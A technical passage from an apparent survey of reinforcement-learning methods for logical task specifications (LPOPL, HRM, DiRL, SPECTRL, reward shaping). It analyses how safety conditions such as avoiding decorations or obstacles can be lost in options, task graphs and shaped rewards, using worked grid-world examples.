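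LPOPL needs more subpolicies than the options approach. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the length of the formula, although Toro Icarte and colleagues report that they didn't run into this in practice. For ten crafting tasks on Minecraft-like grids, LPOPL learned 27 value functions, while the options approach needed eight. When the researchers removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks, LPOPL needed 34, while the options approach needed eight options and ten high-level policies. LPOPL still improved about as fast as the better of the two option baselines early in training. The researchers also prove that LPOPL converges to an optimal policy for every task when it uses tables instead of neural networks.

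### What the baselines' options were paid for

The LTL paper has two baselines that use options. The first, HRL-E, has one option per event. Each option gets its reward and ends when its event becomes true. Only the high-level policy receives the progressed formula.

The second baseline, HRL-L, uses the same options but limits which of them the high-level policy may choose. If the remaining task is "eventually a, and eventually b", only the options for a and b can advance it, so HRL-L removes the rest. The baselines use progression as an input to the high-level policy and, in HRL-L, to filter its choices, but progression doesn't change an option's reward or when the option stops. By this description, the coffee option doesn't keep the "avoid the hazard" condition.

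If we carry the design over to the office grid, having one option per event also means having an option for breaking decorations. Whether HRL-L would remove that option depends on how its filter works. Breaking a decoration doesn't advance the task, but it changes the formula to "false", so a filter that only checks for a change would keep the option.

In their reward-machine paper of the same year, Toro Icarte and the same three colleagues describe their baselines in almost the same way, with one option per event. Each option ends when its event occurs, and its policy learns to reach that event as soon as possible. HRL-RM, the filtered version, removes options that don't lead to reward according to the reward machine. This description alone would suggest that these options ignore decorations too.

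An option trained only to reach one event doesn't keep the "avoid the hazard" condition. In describing their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues say that some tasks require reaching one object while avoiding others, and that they built the options of both baselines to take such constraints into account. These options therefore keep the condition, but the researchers added it by hand and don't say whether it went into the reward, the stopping rule or something else.

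In the 2018 office-world experiments, QRM soon solved all four tasks optimally over 30 trials, while both option baselines settled on worse policies. The options had the guard, so a dropped guard doesn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to the same short-sightedness that limited HRM.

In the office, one set of options is enough because the prohibition is the same in every task. In the water world, the prohibition varies. In the two strict-order tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues list, an option for touching green has to avoid the five other colours, but in the other eight tasks it needn't avoid any. Either the options avoided harmless balls in those eight tasks, or each colour needed two versions of its option, twelve in all (author's own reasoning). On ten random maps, the deep-learning version of QRM clearly beat both baselines, but the score is an average over all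 ten tasks, so it doesn't show how much the strict tasks contributed.

### A night in the shelter

The LTL paper includes an experiment with a safety condition but mentions no change to the options for it. The researchers took the ten crafting tasks and added a rule that the agent must be in a shelter at night. Each step takes an hour, episodes start at noon, and night lasts from 9 pm to 5 am, so the agent has nine steps before its first night. If it is outside after dark, the formula becomes "false" and the agent gets 0.

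The experiment used ten maps. Five were random, and Toro Icarte and colleagues picked the other five from a pool of 1,000, choosing those where solving each subtask in the locally best way does most damage to the overall route. Each method ran three times per map and received the number of hours until sunset as an extra input. The tasks were considerably harder than in the earlier experiments, where training moved on to the next task once the agent solved the current one in 90 per cent of episodes. Here the researchers lowered that threshold to 50 per cent.

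LPOPL outperformed both option baselines and a third baseline that learned each task with a single network. The results appear only as learning curves of normalised reward, with no numerical final scores or count of nights spent outside. The better option baseline, HRL-L, already trailed LPOPL on these tasks before the shelter rule was added, so we can't tell from the curves how much of its shortfall comes from ignoring the rule.

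This experiment is probably also a fairly easy test for options without a guard. The hazard depends on the time of day, which the high-level policy can observe. If the nearest tree is five steps away and sunset is in four, the policy can choose the shelter option instead of the wood option. No option has to take an unusual route to avoid the hazard.

Training an option only to reach one event doesn't always work. Once the wood option starts, it runs until the agent has wood. It heads for the nearest tree, even if another tree a step or two further away is right beside the shelter. The shelter option ends when the agent arrives, but the agent has to stay inside for about eight steps, and Toro Icarte and colleagues don't describe an option for waiting.

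### Two coffee machines

A decoration is a harder case for the high-level policy, because the danger lies in the route and not in the timing. Let the agent stand four steps from coffee machine A, with a decoration on the second step. A clear detour to A takes eight steps. Machine B is six steps away on a clear path, and the office is five clear steps from either machine. The task is F₀, delivery earns 1, and γ is 0.9. (The layout and all its figures are the author's own.)

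| Way to the coffee | Steps | Worth to the coffee option | Worth to the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A, across the decoration | 4 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Machine B | 6 | 0.590 | 0.349 |
| Machine A, by the detour | 8 | 0.478 | 0.282 |

An LPOPL subpolicy for F₀ learns the values in the last column and walks to machine B. An option trained only to reach coffee learns the values in the third column and crosses the decoration every time. More training doesn't help, because the option already maximizes its reward. If anything, a partly trained option is safer, because it may reach machine B by chance.

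The high-level policy learns not to choose the coffee option at this spot, because doing so always ends in a reward of 0. But the agent still needs coffee, and no other option fetches it.

The high-level policy can avoid this problem by starting the coffee option from somewhere else. Suppose the mail room is three clear steps away, and machine B is five steps from the mail room while machine A is seven. If the high-level policy chooses the mail option first, the coffee option will then pick machine B by itself. The whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 11 and is worth 0.282 instead of 0.349. A high-level policy that receives the agent's position as input can discover this solution by trial and error. But it works only if the mail room happens to be in the right place, the way there is clear, and picking up the mail is harmless.

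HRL-L can't use this repair. Picking up mail leaves F₀ unchanged, so the filter removes the mail option as useless. The coffee option is the only one left that could help, and the agent breaks the decoration in every episode. The filter is meant to speed up learning, and in most maps it will, but here it removes the only sequence of options that works.

Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) state in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* that a hierarchy of options rules out some policies, so the best policy that fits the hierarchy can be no better than the best policy overall. Further restricting the choice of options can lower the maximum achievable performance but cannot raise it. In the example, this maximum is 0.349 without options, 0.282 with one option per event, and 0 with the filter.

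A designer could split the event in two and train one option for each machine. The high-level policy could then avoid the decoration by choosing machine B. But if machine B is out of order, the only safe plan is the eight-step detour to machine A. No choice of options produces that detour, because the option for machine A goes straight across the decoration. Letting the high-level policy interrupt options doesn't solve this either. It could stop the agent one cell short of the decoration, but the agent would continue in the same direction when the policy restarted the option.

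Training each option only to reach one event can also make the high-level policy take unnecessary risks. In the original layout, with both machines working and one option per event, the policy can choose between a nine-step route past the decoration and a safe 13-step route by way of the mail room. If the decoration breaks only some of the time, the shorter route is the better of the two up to a risk of 34 per cent at γ = 0.9. A subpolicy trained on F₀ can also take a safe 11-step route directly to machine B, so it would go past the decoration only up to a risk of 19 per cent. When the risk is between 19 and 34 per cent, the high-level policy sends the agent past the decoration although a better, safe route exists. At 25 per cent, for example, it chooses the nine-step route, worth 0.323, over the 13-step route, worth 0.282, because its options don't include the 11-step route, worth 0.349.

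### Options that follow a plan

A planner can do much of the high-level policy's work. It has a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. For instance, "deliver coffee" requires the agent to have coffee. The planner uses this list to compute a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and the agent runs one option for each action.

In *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 workshop paper, Illanes, Yan and colleagues train each option only to reach the states that its action calls for. "Deliver coffee" and "deliver mail" share a single option, which goes to the office. The researchers considered training the options with QRM but decided against it because its policies are specific to one goal and hard to transfer. Options trained only to reach one event are easy to reuse because they keep none of the original task's other conditions,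 so they also lose any requirement to avoid a hazard.

In this design, the high-level policy loses the guard as well. Illanes and colleagues turn the plan into a reward machine with an edge for each action, and any other label leaves the machine in its current state. They describe the decorations as places the agent must not step on, but a decoration is one of those other labels, so the agent can step on it and still collect its reward of 1 at the end. Unless the environment itself stops the agent on that cell, which they don't mention, neither level is rewarded for avoiding it.

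Their experiments measure speed and don't count how many decorations the agents touched. On the office grid, across seven goals with ten starting positions each, agents restricted to a plan with flexible ordering came within about three steps of the best known solutions after 10,000 training episodes. Agents that had the same options and reward machine but could choose any option were more than 12 steps off. In a continuous world with moving animals, the restricted agents found the shorter solution in 6,936 of 8,000 runs.

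In the 2020 paper, an option instead receives the environment's own reward at each step, plus a possible bonus at its goal. On the office grid, the penalty is 1 for an ordinary step and 10 for stepping on a decoration. Every option is therefore penalized for stepping on decorations, whether or not the task forbids it. Suppose again that machine B in the layout above is out of order, so the option has to go to machine A. Without discounting or a bonus, the total penalty is 13 for the straight route and 8 for the eight-step detour, so the option takes the detour. If the detour took 14 steps, the option would cross the decoration instead (author's own arithmetic). It would then carry on to the coffee, and the plan would continue as if the decoration were intact.

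Illanes and colleagues warn, however, that an agent with only negative rewards and a discount factor below 1 may prefer small penalties forever to one large penalty on the way to its goal. With machine B still out of order and γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for wandering forever and 11.5 for taking the straight route to machine A. Without a detour, the option would never fetch the coffee (author's own calculation).

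Their definition of a goal allows a stricter condition, because it lists both events or properties that must be true at the end and others that must be false. The second list is empty for the coffee option in their example. A designer could add to it the property "a decoration is broken", which stays true once it has become true. An option that broke a decoration could then never reach its goal and would keep incurring a penalty of 1 per step. In a deterministic grid without discounting, the option would take a detour around the decorations, however long, if one existed (author's own suggestion).

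In the 2020 results, restricting the agent to a plan sped up learning but left its solutions further from the optimum. On the last of four office tasks, the agent with a flexible plan needed 70,000 training steps to reach solutions typically ten steps from the optimum. With a free choice of options, the agent needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, but eventually came within five steps of the optimum. Plain Q-learning, without options, took 3.85 million training steps and reached the optimum.

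The same paper has a second environment, a Minecraft-like grid, where options often spoil the plan. An agent that carries wood across a tool bench turns it into a plank, even if it needed the wood for something else. The option that was running had not been trained to go around the bench. Illanes and colleagues therefore check the plan during execution. They work backwards from the goal to find what must be true before each remaining action, then find the shortest remaining part of the plan whose conditions hold and continue from there. If the wood is gone, the agent goes back and gets more.

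For the flexible plans, this check significantly improved results on the Minecraft-like grid, although the policies still weren't very good. It works because the agent can find another tree. If the task forbids breaking a decoration, the check can at best detect that the task has failed, because nothing left in the plan can undo the failure.

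## How does DiRL attach a safety condition to each edge?

DiRL trains a separate subpolicy for each edge of a task graph, as HRM does, but it also gives every edge a set of safe trajectories. If the subpolicy for fetching coffee crosses a decoration, the run counts as a failure even if the agent gets the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues had to build such prohibitions into their event options by hand, whereas DiRL copies them onto the edges automatically, as long as the user has written them in the right place.

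Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) introduced DiRL in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. It takes tasks written in SPECTRL, a small language described in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020).

### Four operators

SPECTRL builds on predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single environment state. The user can supply any function as a test. "Reach x" is true close to the point x, for example, and "avoid O" is true everywhere outside the region O. "And" and "or" combine predicates into larger ones, and four operators turn them into tasks:

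- "achieve b": the agent reaches a state where b is true
- "φ ensuring b": the agent satisfies φ, and b is true in every state along the way
- "φ₁; φ₂": the agent satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂
- "φ₁ or φ₂": the agent satisfies at least one of the two

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always" in temporal logic. The coffee task becomes

(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring avoid decorations

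where "avoid decorations" is true on every cell without a decoration. The hole in "until" doesn't arise here. "Ensuring" covers the last state too, so an agent that reaches the office by stepping on a vase in the doorway fails.

### The graph for the coffee task

DiRL translates the task into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a subgoal region, a set of environment states such as all the cells with a coffee machine. Each edge has a safety condition, which is the set of trajectories the agent may take from one region to the next. In an automaton, this condition would be in the guard of a self-loop, but DiRL's graph has no cycles and therefore no self-loops. Two edges out of the same vertex can have different conditions, whereas an automaton would need extra states to represent them.

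Jothimurugan and colleagues build the graph from the inside out. "Achieve coffee" gives two vertices, "start" and "coffee", and an edge on which every trajectory is safe. "Achieve office" gives a similar pair. Sequencing removes the second start vertex and draws an edge from "coffee" to "office". Then "ensuring b" changes the safe set of every edge e:

new safe set of e = old safe set of e ∩ {trajectories in which every state satisfies b}

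It also removes from each subgoal region, except the start, any state that violates b. For the coffee task this leaves two edges (author's own derivation):

| Edge | Region to reach | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| start → coffee | coffee cells without a decoration | those that never touch a decoration |
| coffee → office | office cells without a decoration | those that never touch a decoration |

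There is no sink. A trajectory that touches a decoration simply doesn't belong to the safe set, so it can't complete the edge.

The researchers prove that a run satisfies the SPECTRL task exactly when it follows some path through the graph from the start to a final vertex and stays within the safe set of each edge on that path. The graph has at most one more vertex than the task has operators. This is far smaller than the doubly exponential worst case for LTL automata, but SPECTRL is a weaker language. For example, it has no operator for "do both of these in any order", so the user must write out each order and join them with "or".

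### Where one subtask hands over to the next

In the coffee task, a single "ensuring" covers everything. A user can also give each subtask a condition of its own:

(achieve coffee ensuring b₁); (achieve office ensuring b₂)

The edge from "start" to "coffee" gets b₁. The edge from "coffee" to "office" gets a condition that joins b₁ and b₂. A trajectory is safe on this edge if it can be cut in two so that b₁ is true throughout the first part and b₂ throughout the second. Each part needs at least one state, but the cut can come anywhere. The construction allows this because a run still satisfies "achieve coffee" if the agent has picked up the coffee and walked on, so the first subtask may end well after the agent reaches the machine.

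This freedom can remove a guard that the user thought was there. Suppose decorations only matter once the agent is carrying coffee, and the user writes

achieve coffee; (achieve office ensuring avoid decorations)

Here the first subtask has no condition, so the cut can come just before the last state. An agent that gets the coffee, steps on three decorations and then enters the office still satisfies the task, because only the office cell has to be free of decorations (author's own derivation). The LTL formula "coffee ∧ (¬decoration until office)" forbids stepping on any of the three.

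Attaching the condition to both subtasks, or to the whole sequence, restores the protection. A predicate that reflects past damage would also help. If the environment state records broken decorations and the user writes "ensuring nothing is broken", the last state shows any damage, but the agent then also fails for anything it broke before it had the coffee.

Brackets therefore matter. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) uses a SPECTRL task with n goals in a fixed order, and the accompanying description makes clear that the agent must avoid an obstacle at every time step. The formula lists the goals and ends with "ensuring (avoid(obs))", with no brackets around the sequence. A parser that attached "ensuring" to the last goal alone would let the agent cross the obstacle at any time before the final state.

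### What counts as completing an edge

Let e be an edge from region u to region u′. A run achieves e if it starts in u, reaches u′ at some step i, and the trajectory from the start up to and including step i is in the safe set. The edge policy's objective is to maximise

P(e) = the probability that a run achieves e

which amounts to a reward of 1 for a run that achieves the edge and 0 for any other. (The experiments train on a shaped version of this reward.)

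There is no discount factor in the objective, so the policy has no reason to hurry. In the corridor with the wobbly vase, where HRM preferred the risky route at γ = 0.9, that route has a P(e) of 0.9 and the safe one has 1. The safe one is therefore better for DiRL, and would be even if it were 15 steps longer than the risky one. If the corridor is the only way to the coffee, the best edge policy goes through it, since 0.9 is better than 0. (The comparison is the author's own.)

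DiRL needs no penalty because it treats all failures alike. If one route breaks a vase in 10 per cent of runs, and another never breaks anything but leaves the agent stuck in 20 per cent, the first scores higher under the objective. Users can't specify in SPECTRL that breaking a vase is much worse than failing to get coffee.

The guard also doesn't stop the subpolicy. DiRL runs an edge policy until the agent reaches the next region, then switches to the next policy. If the agent touches a decoration on the way, it still collects the coffee and sets off for the office, even though the run has already failed. In HRM, the same touch would end the option.

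### How a broken guard reaches the planner

DiRL has to choose a path through the graph as well as train the policies along it. It gives each edge a cost,

c(e) = −log P(e)

and estimates P(e) by running the edge policy many times. An edge that always succeeds costs 0, and the cost grows as the policy fails more often. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the path with the lowest total cost is also the one with the highest product of success probabilities. Finding it is a shortest-path problem, and DiRL solves it with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the cheapest path found so far.

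Suppose there are two coffee machines, A and B, and the task allows either. The trained policies turn out to have these success rates (all figures here are the author's own):

| Edge | P(e) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| start → B | 0.85 | 0.163 |
| A → office | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| B → office | 0.90 | 0.105 |

DiRL first trains policies for the two edges out of the start. A is the nearer vertex, so DiRL next trains a policy from A to the office, and the full path through A has length 0.562. B, at distance 0.163, is now the nearest unprocessed vertex. The full path through B has length 0.268, and DiRL returns this path with a success estimate of 0.765.

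Suppose the policy from A always reaches the office but breaks a vase in 40 per cent of runs, and the success test ignores vases. The edge from A to the office would then have a cost of 0. As soon as DiRL had trained that policy, the office would be the nearest vertex, and the search would stop and return the path through A with an estimated success probability of 0.95. The true probability is 0.57, and DiRL would never have tried the route from B to the office. When the success test includes the guard, the planner avoids the vases, although its only information about them is that one of its edges often fails.

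The order of the search also determines where each edge policy starts its training. The policy from B to the office starts in the states where the policy from the start to B leaves the agent, counting only runs that arrived safely, so its training states are similar to those it will start from later. To start there, either the simulator must be able to restart from states the agent has visited, or the agent must run the earlier policies each time.

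For the path that DiRL returns, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that

probability of satisfying the task ≥ exp(−path cost)

The right-hand side is the product of the success probabilities, 0.765 in the example. The true probability can be higher because a run can satisfy the task without completing every edge on the chosen path. For example, the task might be to collect coffee and mail in either order, with DiRL choosing to get the coffee first. If the agent crosses the mail cell on its way to the coffee, the task is complete once it has the coffee, but the policy still sends it to get the mail. If it breaks a decoration on that trip, the second edge fails even though the task has already succeeded (author's own example).

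The theorem concerns true probabilities, while the planner uses estimates from samples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the path is a good one. Each edge policy maximises only its own P(e), so it may bring the agent to a part of the coffee region from which the office is hard to reach safely. HRM's options have the same problem. The researchers also list as a limitation that DiRL uses one path for all runs, even if the best way to continue depends on where in a region the agent is.

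### What the user has to write down

SPECTRL's grammar has no "not", so a user who has defined the predicate "on a decoration" can't negate it and has to supply "avoid decorations" as a second predicate. This is easy to do, since a predicate can be any function of the state, but every prohibition in the graph has to be written by someone. An LTL translator derives the self-loop guard from the whole formula, whereas DiRL only distributes the conditions already in the specification.

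In particular, an edge doesn't forbid the agent to reach other subgoals early. This is helpful in the coffee-and-mail task. The mail doesn't appear in the safe set of the edge from the start to the coffee, so the edge policy, unlike HRM's coffee option, may walk straight across it. Where the order does matter, the user has to say so. In the task from Liu and colleagues, in which the agent must not collect wood before it has the axe, "achieve axe; achieve wood" isn't enough. The user needs

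(achieve axe ensuring avoid wood); achieve wood

The hand-over rule allows the prohibition to end once the agent has left the axe's cell, as the task requires (author's own derivation).

*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) presents LSTS, a later method that adds such conditions automatically. A "teacher" algorithm chooses which edge to train next. The subtask for each edge is to make its label true while keeping the labels of all other edges out of the same vertex false. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid must fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. An agent sent for the first key must therefore not pick up the second.

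Lava enters this definition only through the edge labels, which are "no lava and key 1" and "no lava and key 2". For the first key, the subtask becomes

achieve (¬lava ∧ key 1) ensuring ¬(¬lava ∧ key 2)

The condition after "ensuring" is equivalent to "lava, or no key 2". A step into the lava satisfies it (author's own derivation). The condition now forbids the harmless second key and permits the lava, except on the last step. Dropping the sink edge from the coffee automaton had the same effect, and Shukla and colleagues leave out transitions to sinks. The error has no effect in their grid experiment because the environment ends the episode when the agent touches lava and gives that episode a reward of 0.

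### The rooms experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in 2021 on two maps of connected rooms, one with nine rooms and one with 16. The agent's state is its position, and its action sets a speed and a direction. They compared DiRL with five other methods, including QRM, HRM and the original SPECTRL algorithm, which trains a single policy for the whole task.

One of the five nine-room tasks tests almost nothing but the safety condition. The agent starts in the bottom-left room and must reach the top-left room while avoiding an obstacle in the centre of the room between them, with space to walk around it. Each edge policy trained for between 3,000 and 30,000 episodes of 20 steps. The paper plots the results as learning curves averaged over ten runs, without a table of final scores, and reports that most of the methods did reasonably well on this task. That isn't surprising, because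 the task's graph has just one edge, so there is nothing to plan.

DiRL's advantage appeared when the task also involved a choice of routes. In the hardest nine-room task, the agent must reach the top-right room after going either around the obstacle to the top-left room or to the bottom-right room. The bottom-right route is easier at first, but walls obstruct the path from the bottom-right room to the top-right. None of the baselines learned this task.

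As printed, the formula for this task attaches "avoid" only to the trip to the top-left room. It doesn't forbid the obstacle on the way to the bottom-right, and on the second leg from the top-left it can stop forbidding the obstacle after the first state (author's own derivation). The obstacle isn't in the path of either of these trips, so the omission probably made no difference.

The five 16-room tasks range in length from half a "segment" to four segments. In one segment, the agent goes to the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either remaining corner. The agent must avoid obstacles throughout each task. No baseline got beyond a single segment. DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, both on the original map and on a version with some doors blocked, and the number of training steps it needed grew roughly in line with the number of edges.

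Long tasks are hard because the success rates of their edges multiply. The four-segment task takes eight edges in a row. If each edge policy succeeds in 95 per cent of runs, the whole task succeeds in only about 66 per cent. For the whole task to succeed in 90 per cent of runs, each edge policy must succeed in about 98.7 per cent (this report's arithmetic).

The researchers say the baselines had trouble mainly because they lack high-level planning, and nothing in the results suggests obstacles were the cause. A third set of tasks, in which a robot arm picks up a block, contains no hazard.

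It isn't entirely clear whether the plotted success rates account for safety. The caption of the first set of curves describes them as the probability of achieving the specification, which would include avoiding the obstacle. The appendix describes the same kind of curve as the probability that the policy reaches a final subgoal region. An agent that ran over the obstacle and then reached the right room would count as a success only under the second description.

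The paper notes that the curves for R-AVI, another of the baselines, show the probability of reaching the final region, which is only an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the task. This warning would be odd if all the curves measured the same thing, which favours the stricter reading that the DiRL curves count safety. That reading is probably right, but a separate count of collisions would have been stronger evidence than the obstacle results.

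### Later tests of DiRL

The comparison by Shukla and colleagues reports success rates, which are a clearer measure because touching lava ends the episode, so no run can touch it and still reach the goal. DiRL succeeded in 94 per cent of runs after about 5.5 million interactions with the environment, LSTS in 96 per cent after 2.7 million, and QRM in 5 per cent after 50 million. Lava doesn't easily explain QRM's low rate, because any method that touches it loses the rest of its reward. The more likely cause is the long chain of key, door and goal, which DiRL and LSTS learn one edge at a time.

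*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) includes a harder test of the guard. Its tool, AutoSpec, runs DiRL, looks for edges with a low success rate and tightens the task there. In one nine-room experiment, the agent can reach the goal by the shortest route, through a narrow passage next to a forbidden region, or by a longer, wider route. A policy that maximised P(e) would take the longer route, but the policy that DiRL trained used the passage and satisfied the task in only 30 per cent of runs.

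AutoSpec then collected the last ten states of each run that had ended in the forbidden region, drew the smallest convex shape around them and removed that shape from the edge's safe set. After retraining, the agent took the longer route, and success rose to 75 per cent. The edge's condition had already required the agent to avoid the forbidden region, so the experiment shows how far a trained policy can fall short of the objective.

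Shrinking a safe set can't introduce new violations, because any run that satisfies the tighter task also satisfies the original. But it can rule out good runs. A convex shape around the failures may also contain safe states, and if the passage had been the only way through, removing it would have made the edge impossible to complete (author's own reasoning).

AutoSpec also addresses DiRL's short-sightedness. In another experiment, the goal was out of reach from part of an edge's starting region. AutoSpec identified the starting states from which the agent could reach the goal and trained only from those, which raised success from 40 to 80 per cent.

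On larger maps with 100 rooms and random walls, plain DiRL's estimated success rate stagnated at about 20 per cent. With AutoSpec it reached about 60 per cent according to the main text, or 50 per cent according to the appendix. These estimates multiply the success rates of separate edges, each measured over 1,000 runs, instead of measuring complete runs. The product is a valid lower bound on the success rate of complete runs only if the runs for each edge start where the previous policy leaves the agent.

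An estimate from samples may not be enough where a collision would be serious. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) keeps DiRL's graph but requires a proof for each edge policy. Its method, CLAPS, learns each policy together with a function that assigns a number to every state. The number is never negative, is at most 1 where the edge starts, and is at least λ in the unsafe region, for some λ greater than 1. Until the agent reaches the target or the unsafe region, the number must fall on average with every step.

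If a quantity starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 20, the agent touches the hazard in at most 5 per cent of runs, and two such edges in a row succeed with a probability of at least 90 per cent (author's own calculation; CLAPS uses a tighter bound). CLAPS's guarantee requires knowing how the environment moves, including the distribution of its random disturbances, whereas DiRL needs only a simulator.

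## Can reward shaping weaken the guard?

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and it can weaken the guard in both HRM and DiRL. HRM's shaping is safe for a policy that learns the whole task, but an option stops before receiving all of the shaping reward. With the wrong settings, the option gains more from breaking a decoration than from fetching the coffee. DiRL evaluates its edge policies with a strict success test but trains them on a different reward, which can favour a short path across the hazard over a detour around it.

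### Why shaping normally leaves the best policy alone

The coffee task pays a single reward at the very end, so an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Extra reward along the way helps, but if the designer is careless, the agent may find it profitable to collect the same extra reward over and over. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

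γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a state with higher potential and takes away the same amount when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best, and that any other kind of added reward can, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

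The reason becomes clear when we add up the rewards over a run from s₀ to s_N. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term can affect which policy is best because it depends on where the run ends. The last term can't, since it is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between an exit with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and an exit with reward 100 and potential 10. The state before them has potential 0. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent takes the exit with reward 0. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including when time runs out.

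### The coffee task at γ = 0.9

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials from the reward machine alone. They treat it as an environment in which the agent can produce any label at every step, and calculate the best discounted reward v(u) from each automaton state u. In the coffee task, v(u1) is 1, because one step to the office earns the reward, and v(u0) is 0.9. The potential is −v(u), so it is −0.9 in u0, −1 in u1 and 0 in both terminal states.

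| Step | Machine's reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in u0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay in u1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Break a decoration in u1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration looks alarming. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they can't give good and bad terminal states different potentials because the method requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

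Over the whole task, the agent gets the 0.9 whether or not it breaks a decoration. It gets 0.9 if it breaks one on the first step, and also if it waits nine steps and breaks one on the tenth, because the shaping rewards for waiting exactly offset the discounting. Waiting forever is worth 0.9 too. An agent that delivers the coffee on step 14 gets 0.9 + 0.254 = 1.154, so it is ahead by 0.254, just as it was without shaping (author's own arithmetic). QRM and CRM can therefore use shaping without weakening the guard.

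The agent receives no reward for the step that picks up the coffee, which is less than it would have received for standing still. It makes up the difference in u1, where the reward for waiting is slightly higher and the reward for delivery is 2 instead of 1.

### When an option stops at the coffee

An HRM option never reaches that later reward because it stops as soon as the automaton changes state. The coffee option's run therefore ends in u1, where the potential is −1 rather than 0, which is the situation Grześ warns about.

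With a bonus r⁺ of 1 and a penalty r⁻ of 0, the three possible outcomes are worth the following (the derivations and figures for HRM in this section are the author's own):

coffee after n steps: 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

break a decoration, at any time: 0.9

wait forever: 0.9

Without shaping, the values were 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, 0 and 0. Shaping shrinks the margin in favour of coffee to a tenth of its size. If the coffee is four steps away, the margin falls from 0.729 to 0.073, and at 50 steps it falls from 0.006 to 0.0006. The reduction is larger when the discount factor is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, shaping leaves a hundredth of the margin.

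If the option learns its values exactly, a smaller margin doesn't change how it ranks the routes or which risks it accepts, because every route has lost the same proportion of its advantage over waiting. A negative r⁻ even becomes more effective, because shaping doesn't shrink it. In the corridor with the wobbly vase, the penalty needed to make the option take the safe route would fall from 1.78 to 0.18.

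But the option has to learn these values, and small differences take longer to learn. Suppose the coffee is four steps away, a decoration is next to the agent, and the option has already learned what the coffee is worth. With the tabular experiments' starting value of 2 and learning rate of 0.5, the option has to break the decoration twice without shaping, or four times with it, before that move looks worse than going for the coffee. A neural network may never reliably distinguish 0.9006 from 0.9.

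The option's ranking of outcomes can also reverse. Suppose the delivery reward is 2 instead of 1, while r⁺ stays at 1. The potentials double, and getting the coffee after n steps is now worth 1.8 − 0.8 · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, or 1.217 at four steps. Breaking a decoration and waiting forever are each worth 1.8, so both rank above fetching the coffee.

Which of the two the option settles on depends on details such as the starting values. If all values start at 0, the option soon learns that the decoration gives an immediate reward of 1.8, while its estimate for waiting rises slowly, so it heads for the decoration. If they start at 2, the estimate for waiting falls more slowly than the estimate for the decoration, so the option tends to wait.

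To avoid the reversal, the rewards on the target edge must outweigh the potential that the option leaves behind. For an option from u to a non-terminal state u_t, this means

r⁺ + (machine's reward on the edge) > γ · v(u_t)

In the original coffee task, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.9. The option that carries the coffee to the office does not have this problem, because it stops in a terminal state with a potential of 0 and keeps its full margin.

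The condition can fail even if no single reward is larger than 1. Suppose a reward machine for patrolling A, B, C and D gives a reward of 1 per round and then restarts. Because the agent can keep collecting rewards, v is about 2.36 once it has visited A, and the right side of the condition for the option that goes to A is 2.12. The options for A, B and C all fail the condition, so under them the agent does better by breaking a decoration. If the machine ended after one round, all four options would satisfy the condition.

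A more severe r⁻ is only a partial fix. It makes hitting a decoration worse than waiting, but waiting is still better than reaching the coffee, so the option avoids the decorations but never reaches the coffee.

### Mail becomes worse than a vase

In the coffee-and-mail task, shaping also changes the relative values of the coffee option's wrong exits. v is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 once the agent has either item and 1 once it has both. The table gives the value of each outcome if it happens on the next step, relative to waiting forever.

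| How the coffee option ends | No shaping | Shaping as published | Potential set to 0 where the option stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Mail | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Broken decoration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without shaping, mail and a vase are equally bad for the option. With shaping, picking up the mail, a useful part of the task, becomes much worse because it leads to a state with a strongly negative potential, while the sink has a potential of 0.

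The difference matters when the agent can't fully control its movements. Suppose two six-step routes lead to the coffee. On one, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of slipping onto the mail cell on the third step. On the other, it may break a vase on the third step. The option takes the route with the vase if the chance of breaking it is below about 68 per cent.

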